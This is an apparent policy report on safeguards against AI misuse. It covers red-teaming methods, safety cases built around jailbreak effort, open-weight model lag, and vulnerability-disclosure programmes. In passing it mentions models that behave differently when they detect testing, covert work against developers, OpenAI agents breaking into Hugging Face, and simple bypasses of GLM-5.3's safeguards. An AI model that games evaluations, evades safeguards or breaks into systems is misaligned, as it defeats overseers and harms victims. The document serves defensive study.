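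Vetting takes time that defenders may not have. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. In August, it promised in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* to expand the verification programme, with Mythos-class access to follow, and the three tiers opened in October. For about six months, security teams outside the selected group had no regular way to apply for a model of that class, while attackers were using weaker models to break into organisations.

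Defenders who get access can lose it suddenly. On 12 June, the US government responded to the Amazon finding by barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security and technology industries.

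Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that more than 200 companies and governments had it by early June. A security company without access may be unable to match the products of one that has it. Axios also notes that developers have a commercial reason as well as a safety reason for selective access, because it lets them keep selling powerful models while appearing careful.

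Published criteria are fairer than private lobbying, but they still favour established organisations. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. Independent researchers can't get it, however skilled they are. A firm also needs separate approval to use its access on behalf of clients, which matters to hospitals and small businesses that hire outside firms because they have no security team.

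Some of these defenders can be given partial access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* describes products in which Mythos 5 examines software, gives the user only certain outputs, such as a description of a flaw or a proposed patch, and rejects requests to carry out an attack. This spreads the benefit more widely with less risk, although a description of an unpatched flaw in someone else's software is still useful to an attacker.

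### Why the best-protected models had a clean record

The strongest real-world evidence for these safeguards is that Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026. Across all seven areas of misuse it investigated, the only case involving these models was illicit distillation.

Anthropic's tests before launch suggest that the safeguards contributed to this. With the classifiers set to block requests rather than pass them to Opus, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. The testers weren't trying to evade the safeguards, so the result doesn't show how well the classifiers would stop a determined attacker.

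There are several other possible explanations. One is that Fable was available only briefly. The public could use it for three days in June and then throughout July and August, or about 65 of the 274 days that Anthropic's report covers. Suppose the company had caught six attackers, each active on one random day of those 274. Even if all six would have chosen Fable whenever they could, there is about a 20% chance that none was active on a day when it was available.

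Many real operations lasted weeks, which makes an overlap more likely. But investigations also take time. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* dates the report to 10 September, so an attack that began in late August could easily have been discovered too late to be included. Mythos was available for longer, but only to vetted organisations, which would probably have produced few attackers even without technical safeguards.

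Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, though the 30-day rule makes this less likely by giving it more complete records for Fable than for many earlier models. Users whose requests look ordinary are the hardest to detect, and the company found the Russian buyer and the dating-app studio only after both had done a good deal of work. A scammer using Fable to translate messages would be at least as hard to spot. The safeguards could also affect the count. If Fable's classifiers passed an attacker's request to Opus 4.8, any harmful help would have come from Opus and might have counted as misuse of Opus.

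The remaining explanation is that offenders chose easier models. Some had little reason to try others, since they were already breaking into organisations with Opus and Sonnet. Others clearly wanted a better model. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released, and failed every time.

Safeguards deserve some credit if they drove offenders to weaker models. In the clearest example, Anthropic found someone planning risky research on bird flu, though it doesn't claim that this researcher meant any harm. Its classifiers blocked such work on stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which it thinks provided mainly clerical help. The research platform instead used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. In that case the safeguard kept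 Claude from answering those requests but may have prevented little harm.

The safeguards on Fable probably turned some attackers away, but the clean record can't show how many. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing how often Fable's classifiers stopped apparent attacks, how many of the users they stopped then switched to another Claude model, and how much misuse it found per million sessions on each model. The period after October will be a harder test, because many more people can now apply to use Anthropic's strongest models with fewer safeguards.

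## Red-teaming of safeguards

Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system or its safeguards fail, so that the developer can fix or measure the failures. Qiao and colleagues describe it as dedicated people actively looking for vulnerabilities, limitations and opportunities for misuse. It directly tests how well a safeguard would hold against someone determined to get past it, which a low count of known misuse can't show.

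### How it differs from other tests

Red-teaming of safeguards measures how hard it is to get a hosted model to write an exploit when its safeguards are on, whereas a capability evaluation measures how well the model can write exploits without them. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into a network, such as the one where the developer stores the model's parameters. An audit checks whether the developer followed the law or its own policy, for example by running every test it had promised. A developer could pass the audit even if the red team got past the safeguards in an afternoon, because the rules may require only that the test be run.

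People have sometimes used "red-teaming" to include capability evaluation. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) used the term both for experts probing a model's capabilities and for experts trying to break its safeguards. An older statement that a company red-teamed its model could mean either.

### What a result can show

A single successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is secure. Suppose 20 testers each test a model for 100 hours and never get past its safeguards. If successes come at random, those 2,000 hours can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, an average of one success every 670 hours. At that rate, if 1,000 people each tried for ten hours after release, they would succeed about 15 times in total.

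The amount of skilled effort needed to bypass a safeguard is therefore more informative than a pass or a fail. The AI Security Institute's study of fraud advice was deliberately low-effort, so it provides little evidence of what a gang could get with a month of work.

The effort needed to defeat safeguards is hard to compare over time. If a team needs five hours to defeat one model's safeguards and 50 hours for the next model's, the safeguards may have become ten times stronger, or the team may have been lucky the first time. Testers can also automate their attempts, so an hour of one person's work may now produce far more attempts than it did two years ago. A trend is convincing only if the testers' skill, tools and list of requests stay roughly the same, or if someone corrects for the changes.

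Failures also differ in how general they are. Some jailbreaks work for only one harmful question. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a method that anyone can easily apply to any question to get the answer an unrestricted model would give.

Clymer and colleagues propose measuring effort and generality together. Experts write a list of harmful requests, and each tester tries to get them all answered. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model), and the developer plots each tester's total against the hours spent. Suppose one tester gets a full answer every four hours and has ten after 40 hours, while another has none by then but gets 50 in the next two hours. The second result is much worse for the developer, although that tester was behind for nearly the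 whole test.

The last measure is how quickly the developer fixes a failure. After the Amazon finding, Anthropic returned Fable 5 to service with a new classifier 19 days after the government order. But it could start on the fix only because it knew about the failure, and a criminal who found one would have kept it secret.

### Who does the testing

A developer's own staff know the system best and can start testing early. But they may share the blind spots of the people who built the safeguards, so Shah and colleagues recommend using a separate internal team or outside partners. They would also give the red team advantages, such as slightly loosened safeguards.

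Government institutes test models too. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* explains that the institute evaluates both models' capabilities and their safeguards against misuse. The institute has argued elsewhere that repeated tests let governments track safeguards over time and adjust their response.

Developers also bring in private testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes and three private organisations, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, as testers of its o3 model. It gave outside testers early versions as well as the final candidates for release. Much outside testing measures a model's capabilities rather than its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the work on GPT-5 as capability assessments in areas such as offensive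 cybersecurity and deception.

Paid public challenges reach the widest range of people, because anyone who finds a failure can report it for a reward. The reward has to compete with what a criminal would pay for it. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price is below what a novice offender could conceivably afford.

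### Outside assessors inside the companies

Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside assessors into their offices and some of their internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and said METR would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions.

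Redaction can remove much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly how much is missing, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

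OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. The table draws on the company's descriptions, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It also draws on announcements by two of the assessors, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

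| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
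| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks, no payment from OpenAI, no publishing of results on internal-only models |

OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

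Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to similar redactions, and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends.

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised access like an employee's, but critics say the programme doesn't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The critics are right that the access falls short of the promise, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable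 to an employee's. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

For misuse, a bigger limitation is that the four assessments at OpenAI concern how models behave of their own accord, not what hostile customers can get from them. The case for working inside the company is also strongest for studying such behaviour. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Fraudsters deal only with the finished product, so someone testing safeguards against fraud probably needs less access to training and more access to the classifiers and to records of bans and of what banned users did next.

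Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is easier to justify for safeguards against misuse than for most other subjects, because a detailed account of an unfixed failure would help offenders. Without a deadline, though, a company could use the same rule to keep an embarrassing result quiet.

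### From effort to a safety case

Suppose a red team needs 200 hours to get past a model's safeguards. Whether that is enough depends on who would try, how long they would persist and how much damage they could do. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for a hypothetical developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. It concludes that the harm the model adds stays below a threshold set in advance, and it rests on five premises:

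1. The model could add that much harm in only one way, by helping novices with a particular kind of attack.
2. The red team's results don't overstate the effort those novices would need.
3. Given how many novices would try and how long they would persist, that effort keeps the added harm below the threshold.
4. If the risk begins to rise, the developer will notice and correct it within a month.
5. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

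To estimate how the effort of getting past safeguards affects expected losses, the developer averages the chance that a crime succeeds over the different amounts of time people are willing to spend on it. Safeguards lower this average by using up some of that time. In the hypothetical example below, 200 people a year attempt a crime that causes $1 million of damage if it succeeds, and getting past the safeguards takes 200 hours.

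| Hours a person will spend | Share of people | Chance without the model | Chance with the model, no safeguards | Chance with the model and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 300 | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 600 | 20% | 5% | 30% | 15% |
| Average chance | | 1.3% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Expected loss per year | | $2.6 million | $20 million | $7.2 million |

Getting past the safeguards takes 200 hours, so someone willing to spend 300 hours has only 100 left, and their chance of success falls from 10% to 2%. The model adds $17.4 million in harm a year without safeguards and $4.6 million with them. If the threshold is $5 million, the developer can release the model with the safeguards.

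The margin is thin, however. The added loss rises to $10.2 million if offenders need only 100 hours to get past the safeguards and their chance of success with the unrestricted model is 6% after 200 hours of useful work and 23% after 500. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think it is generally better than no model. Cautious estimates help, but developers who are too cautious will restrict models that are safe enough.

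### Testers and offenders

Clymer and colleagues assume testers who are more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for, have at least the same resources, and earn large sums for succeeding. These novices have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The Russia-linked spies and ShinyHunters affiliates in Anthropic's September report were not novices, so a developer worried about them would need better testers and a separate estimate of how long such groups keep trying.

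Testers also have to obey the law. They can't buy stolen accounts or borrow someone's identity, so experts have to estimate how much time this would save. Clymer and colleagues measure the time lost to account bans separately. The main red team keeps its accounts but has hours added to its score whenever it would have lost one, and a second team works out how long it takes to get back in. Some offenders lose little time to a ban. For example, the operators of the research platform Anthropic banned were back within days.

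The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. If a model refuses more readily when it detects a test, the red team will overestimate the effort offenders need to misuse it. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues considered serious deception of this kind implausible, but a developer would have to make that case again for today's models.

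Listing the requests to test is harder for fraud. If a scammer needs only friendly messages, the model may not refuse to write them, so testers can't measure the effort needed to get past a refusal. Cyberattacks can take so many routes that no list covers them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the harmful tasks that are easiest or look most innocent, reasoning that someone who can't get help with those probably can't get help with the rest.

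### When a failure spreads

The calculation treats each attempt as independent, but people share what they find. One skilled person can spend 200 hours developing a universal jailbreak and post it online, and everyone else then needs almost no time to get past the safeguards. In the example, expected losses would rise towards $20 million a year. If the easier method also attracted twice as many people, losses would rise towards $40 million a year.

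Under the safety case, the developer keeps testing after release, watches for ways around the safeguards that others have found, and corrects the problem within a month, if necessary by restricting access. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak, risk took three months to cross the threshold, which left enough time for a correction. The simulation assumed that the number of attempts stayed the same.

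The delay exists because the novices that Clymer and colleagues consider need weeks or months of work to cause large-scale harm. Many real crimes are much faster, such as the three-hour cloud takeover in Anthropic's September report. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that developers probably couldn't respond quickly enough to such threats, and leave the problem open. Stopping fast attacks therefore depends on safeguards that work from the start or on the victims' own defences.

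Outsiders have to take a developer's promise to keep its safeguards in place partly on trust. The developer may come under pressure to loosen them because they annoy paying customers, and the main evidence that it won't is its own written policy. Outside assessors could check whether the safeguards stayed in place if their access lasted longer than a few months.

### When offenders use another model

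A safety case covers one developer's model, but an offender can choose whichever sufficiently capable model has the weakest safeguards. The research platform took roughly this approach when it sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

The calculation can also hide harm that models cause together, because it subtracts the losses that would occur without the new model, including losses from crimes committed with models already on sale. Suppose a rival sells an equally capable model with equally strong safeguards. Losses are then already about $7.2 million a year, and if offenders gain nothing from having a choice of models, the new one adds almost nothing. Each developer could make a sound case that its own model adds little by treating the other's as part of the background, even if losses were nearly three times what they would be with neither model. A threshold for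 the total harm from all models would avoid this, but no developer could show on its own that the total was below it.

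## Open-weight models and resold access

An offender who is refused or banned by one developer can look for another way to get a capable model. The third premise of the argument for high misuse potential is that such ways exist and give offenders a model they can use. Martin reports that in November 2026 Britain's NCSC said AI was lowering attackers' costs, largely because hacking frameworks were widely available along with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a hosted model.

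### Four ways to get a model

Anyone can download an open-weight model without opening an account and run it where the developer can't see how they use it. For hosted models, a reseller can open or buy accounts and pass on its customers' requests, so the developer sees the reseller and not the person asking. A thief can use a genuine customer's access key, and the customer gets the bill. A banned user can open a new account.

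Only the first route avoids every safeguard. Someone using a resold account or a stolen key has bypassed the identity check, but the model's training and the classifiers still apply. Resellers also weaken monitoring. If 500 customers share 50 accounts, an account's history no longer describes one person, and one offender's requests may be scattered among those of ordinary users.

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains examples of all three hosted routes. The fake dating apps mostly used accounts linked to resellers, and the operators of the banned research platform returned within days. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys during several break-ins, and attackers can use such keys for further break-ins at the victim's expense. According to Anthropic, one attacker then used a stolen key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain and continue attacking a nonprofit.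 The lone hacker who targeted European political parties also used stolen keys.

These routes worked for Anthropic's ordinary models but less well for its strongest ones. The Russian-speaking group, for example, failed more than a dozen times to reach an unreleased model. Banned users who keep coming back to Claude evidently want something that a free open-weight model doesn't give them, whether better performance or just convenience.

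### How far open models lag

An open model's lag is the time since a hosted model first did equally well on the same tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's estimates, most of which use its overall capability index. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, compares scores on 17 benchmarks, including eight whose questions are not public.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of cyber ability from the summer of 2026. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

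| Source | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | General, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AI Security Institute, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
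| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

The best current estimate is that open models lag by about four months in general ability and four to seven months on cyber tasks. The general figure may be too low because developers can train on material that resembles public tests, which would explain why the lag is longer on private ones. The cyber figure may be slightly too high because the AI Security Institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

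A later result fits the same range. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

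A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability when the best models are improving quickly. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. The AI Security Institute had placed the same model only months behind, but Mythos Preview arrived during those months.

Open models are also cheap to run. A full attempt at one of the institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro did not get as far into the network, so the saving is most useful against the many targets with simple weaknesses. The saving doesn't matter to an attacker with a stolen key, who pays nothing for access.

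### Whether offenders can get what they need

The premise is easiest to accept for fraud and intimidation. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models within a year or less. If that still holds, a fraudster can now privately run a model as capable as the hosted ones that scam workers used every day in early 2025. The Chinese operators who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi probably ran their own models instead of using ChatGPT. Anthropic banned the consultant who built Mali's surveillance platform, but the platform still runs on local models.

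The premise is also well supported for common cyberattacks. The NCSC names open models and resellers as causes of lower costs in attacks it has seen, though it doesn't say how many attackers use each. Open-model use is hard to count because no company has records of it, so cases from Anthropic and OpenAI may overstate the importance of hosted models.

Until the summer of 2026, offenders had no obvious way to get a model that could write sophisticated exploits by itself. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that GLM-5.3 changed this. It can build complete exploits without help, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards.

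Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. Their description of GLM-5.3's ability has some independent support from CAISI, which also rated it the most cyber-capable open model. But GLM-5.3 can have the same kind of ability as Mythos Preview without being as good. Barry's estimate, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, would put the model level with the best hosted models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared.

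### What a few months are worth

If open models catch up within months, vetting customers and filtering requests can only delay offenders. Critics can reasonably ask why honest users should put up with these restrictions for only a delay. But the delay reduces harm if defenders use the time.

Suppose defenders need 12 months to repair the weaknesses that a new hosted model can exploit, and an equally capable open model arrives after five. If they start work when the hosted model appears, they are exposed for seven months. If they wait until attacks begin, they are exposed for the full 12, and the five-month gap between the models only postpones the damage.

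Some defenders did start early. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That is substantial progress, but the figure doesn't show how many were fixed, and attackers can exploit a flaw until a fix reaches users.

A published security fix can help attackers until users receive it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and produced working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Loading a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read files on a victim's computer. Developers who find flaws faster therefore also have to deliver updates faster.

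The head start was also unevenly shared. Many security teams couldn't apply for Mythos until October, while anyone could download GLM-5.3 from August, so the restriction delayed those teams' access longer than it delayed attackers'. This is a good argument for vetting defenders more quickly, but not much of an argument against restricting everyone else, because an unrestricted release would have helped attackers too, in April rather than August.

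A delay of a few months may not be enough. According to Martin, the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The delay helps most with software that updates itself and least with machines that go years without updates, such as some in hospitals.

### What defenders and researchers gain

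Open models have benefits that a hosted service can't easily match. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to an AI company, and no developer can change or withdraw it later. The second advantage became more obvious in June, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Some safety research, including some by the AI Security Institute, also requires access to a model's parameters.

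Defenders also use open models against real attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Cisco has released open models called Antares that look for flaws in code. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This matters most to people excluded from verified access, such as independent researchers.

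Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its defences. Who is right seems to depend on the victim. A software company can turn a model's findings into a fix for all its customers, but a small organisation with no security staff gains little from a model it doesn't know how to use.

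### Marginal risk

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it enables beyond what offenders could already do with other models and existing tools such as search engines. At the time there was little evidence that open models added much risk, so the standard was a useful check on exaggerated fears.

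The low marginal risk of releasing a better open-weight model still favours openness for much of fraud. Offenders already have models that write and translate fluently, so a better one probably adds little to a typical scam. But the marginal risk is low partly because of earlier releases, and this doesn't mean that open models as a whole do little harm.

How much an open release adds to what cyberattackers can already do now depends on the model. GLM-5.2 was roughly equal to versions of Opus that attackers were already misusing, so they may have gained more from its price and privacy than from its ability. Releasing GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to defend on these grounds. The hosted models they most resemble, or approach, have strong safeguards, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos or Fable models up to August. Open release therefore gives attackers abilities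 they apparently couldn't get before. How much harm will follow is uncertain, because the NCSC was still seeing attackers exploit familiar weaknesses in November, long after GLM-5.3 came out.

Assessing each release by its marginal risk can miss harm that builds up over many releases, as can a safety case for a single model. If every new open model raised losses by 20% over the one before, losses would nearly triple after six releases. Comparing each model with what was available a year earlier would reveal the increase, but it would also count other developers' contributions against the latest one.

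The calculation is even harder because developers can't take back a model's weights after releasing them. They have to be right in advance about everything people might later do with the model, including the effect of better scaffolds and further training, whereas the developer of a hosted model can correct a bad estimate by tightening access.

### Proposals for reducing the risk

Developers could remove dangerous material before training so that the model has less harmful ability to unlock. Moonshot removed cyber-related data and practice tasks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while trying to keep its general coding skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

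That effect is real, but K3.1 Pro still beat its predecessor and later matched Mythos 5 in the AI Security Institute's tests. Filtering slowed the spread of hacking ability but didn't stop it, probably because much of hacking is programming and reasoning about software, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone with the parameters could also train the model on the missing material. Filtering is even less useful against fraud, because the ability to hold a friendly conversation doesn't come from a separate body of data that could be removed.

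Another proposal is to build in safeguards that are hard to remove. The AI Security Institute says that people with access to a model's parameters can often reverse ordinary refusal training easily. In its tests, recent open models offered little resistance even with their safeguards in place. The institute says no current approach guarantees safety, but thinks combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

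The case for testing before release is stronger, because a developer can't recall the weights afterwards. Tests can distinguish weaker models from stronger ones. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 took full control of the target program in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models averaged 20. But the results often come too late. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, after the model's release in August, and the AI Security Institute published its results for K3.1 Pro on 8 December, about a month after the weights came out.

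Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. A longer gap between announcement and release would let outsiders test a model while its developer could still decide not to release the weights. It would also delay honest users, and testing helps only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework doesn't cover open models.

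Identity checks on cloud customers can hinder misuse of the strongest open models only if those models are too large for most people to run on their own computers. K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters, which would fill about 1,500 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so most people would have to rent computers to run it. A cloud company that knew its customers could refuse some offenders and help police identify others. Criminals do use ordinary cloud services. The ShinyHunters affiliate who searched 1.8 million Android apps, for example, used ten rented Amazon machines.

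But that search probably needed far less computing power than running a very large model, so a check on only the biggest rentals would have missed it. The check also wouldn't affect governments with their own computers, and thieves can take over other people's cloud accounts just as they steal AI keys. It would lose much of its value once smaller models caught up. It could plausibly add months to the delay, but the evidence for it is an argument about hardware, not a trial.

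Acting against resellers could cut off many offenders at once, though some would move to open-weight models. It would also cut off ordinary people who use resellers because a developer doesn't sell in their country. Anthropic's cases show that developers can recognise accounts linked to resale networks, but they don't show that closing those accounts reduces misuse for long. Resellers can replace closed accounts, so a lasting rise in the price of resold access would be better evidence of success than the number of accounts closed.

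## Defences and rules outside the model

Safeguards on hosted models can delay offenders, but how much harm the delay prevents depends on how potential victims, software makers, banks and governments use that time. The fourth premise of the argument for high misuse potential is that defenders benefit less from AI than attackers do, or benefit later.

### The balance between offence and defence

The offence–defence balance describes how much defenders must spend to cancel out extra effort by attackers. When attackers spend another $1 million, the balance favours defence if defenders can bring losses back down for $100,000, and offence if doing so costs them $10 million.

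Cyberattacks are the easiest of the three harms to defend against, fraud is harder, and intimidation is the hardest. One repair to a software flaw can protect everyone who installs it. People who have learned to recognise a scammer posing as a lawyer may still be fooled by one posing as their daughter. Training would not remove the fear of a dissident whose parents live within reach of the secret police, because that fear is justified.

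A software fix protects only the people who install it. Suppose half of the computers still carrying a flaw install the fix every ten days. If attackers need 30 days to turn the published fix into a working attack, one computer in eight is still vulnerable when they begin. If AI cuts their work to one day, 93% are still vulnerable. To get back to one in eight, half of the remaining computers would have to update every eight hours, and AI can't make organisations such as hospitals restart their machines that often.

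### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. It gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own products for flaws. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and reported the flaws it found to the people who maintain it.

The best-known assessment, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), is hostile. It examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws as it stood on 2 November. The ledger listed 217 as fixed. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers but not marked fixed. The rest were duplicates (1,654), withdrawn (419) or not yet reported (193).

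The figure of 217 understates the number of repairs. On its own dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the larger figure includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report. He also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain the company's sharp tone.

The table also includes earlier figures from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier review by the same VulnCheck researcher.

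| | Late May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, by Anthropic's headline count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck emphasizes the last row, which shows only 15 fixes in two months. The headline count shows 208, which is still few compared with nearly 12,000 new suspected flaws. Only about 12% of the reported flaws had a fix by November, but more than half had been reported less than two months earlier, so the percentage should rise.

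Neither count includes the flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, and those fixes may be most of the benefit. Anthropic said in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Nobody outside these companies can check how many of those patches were important.

There are too few people to check and repair the flaws that the models find. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the suspected flaws and judged 94.2% of them real, including some that someone else had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

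In October, Anthropic released a scanner that lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to projects that had asked for all reports, verified or not. This gets information to maintainers faster but leaves the checking to them, and they are often volunteers. By early November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of the 45 reports he received. Nineteen of the 34 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones, and nine were still undecided. The same tool might be more useful to projects that have been searched less thoroughly than curl.

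Many others besides Anthropic also send vulnerability reports. GitHub, which hosts much open-source software, says researchers are using its private reporting channel at record scale (Evans, 2026, *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*).

Duplicate reports waste maintainers' time, but they may also show that a flaw is easy to find. If several defenders find it independently, an attacker with a similar model could too. Anthropic says it has confirmed many flaws that it hasn't yet had the capacity to report, and an attacker who finds one of them first could exploit it.

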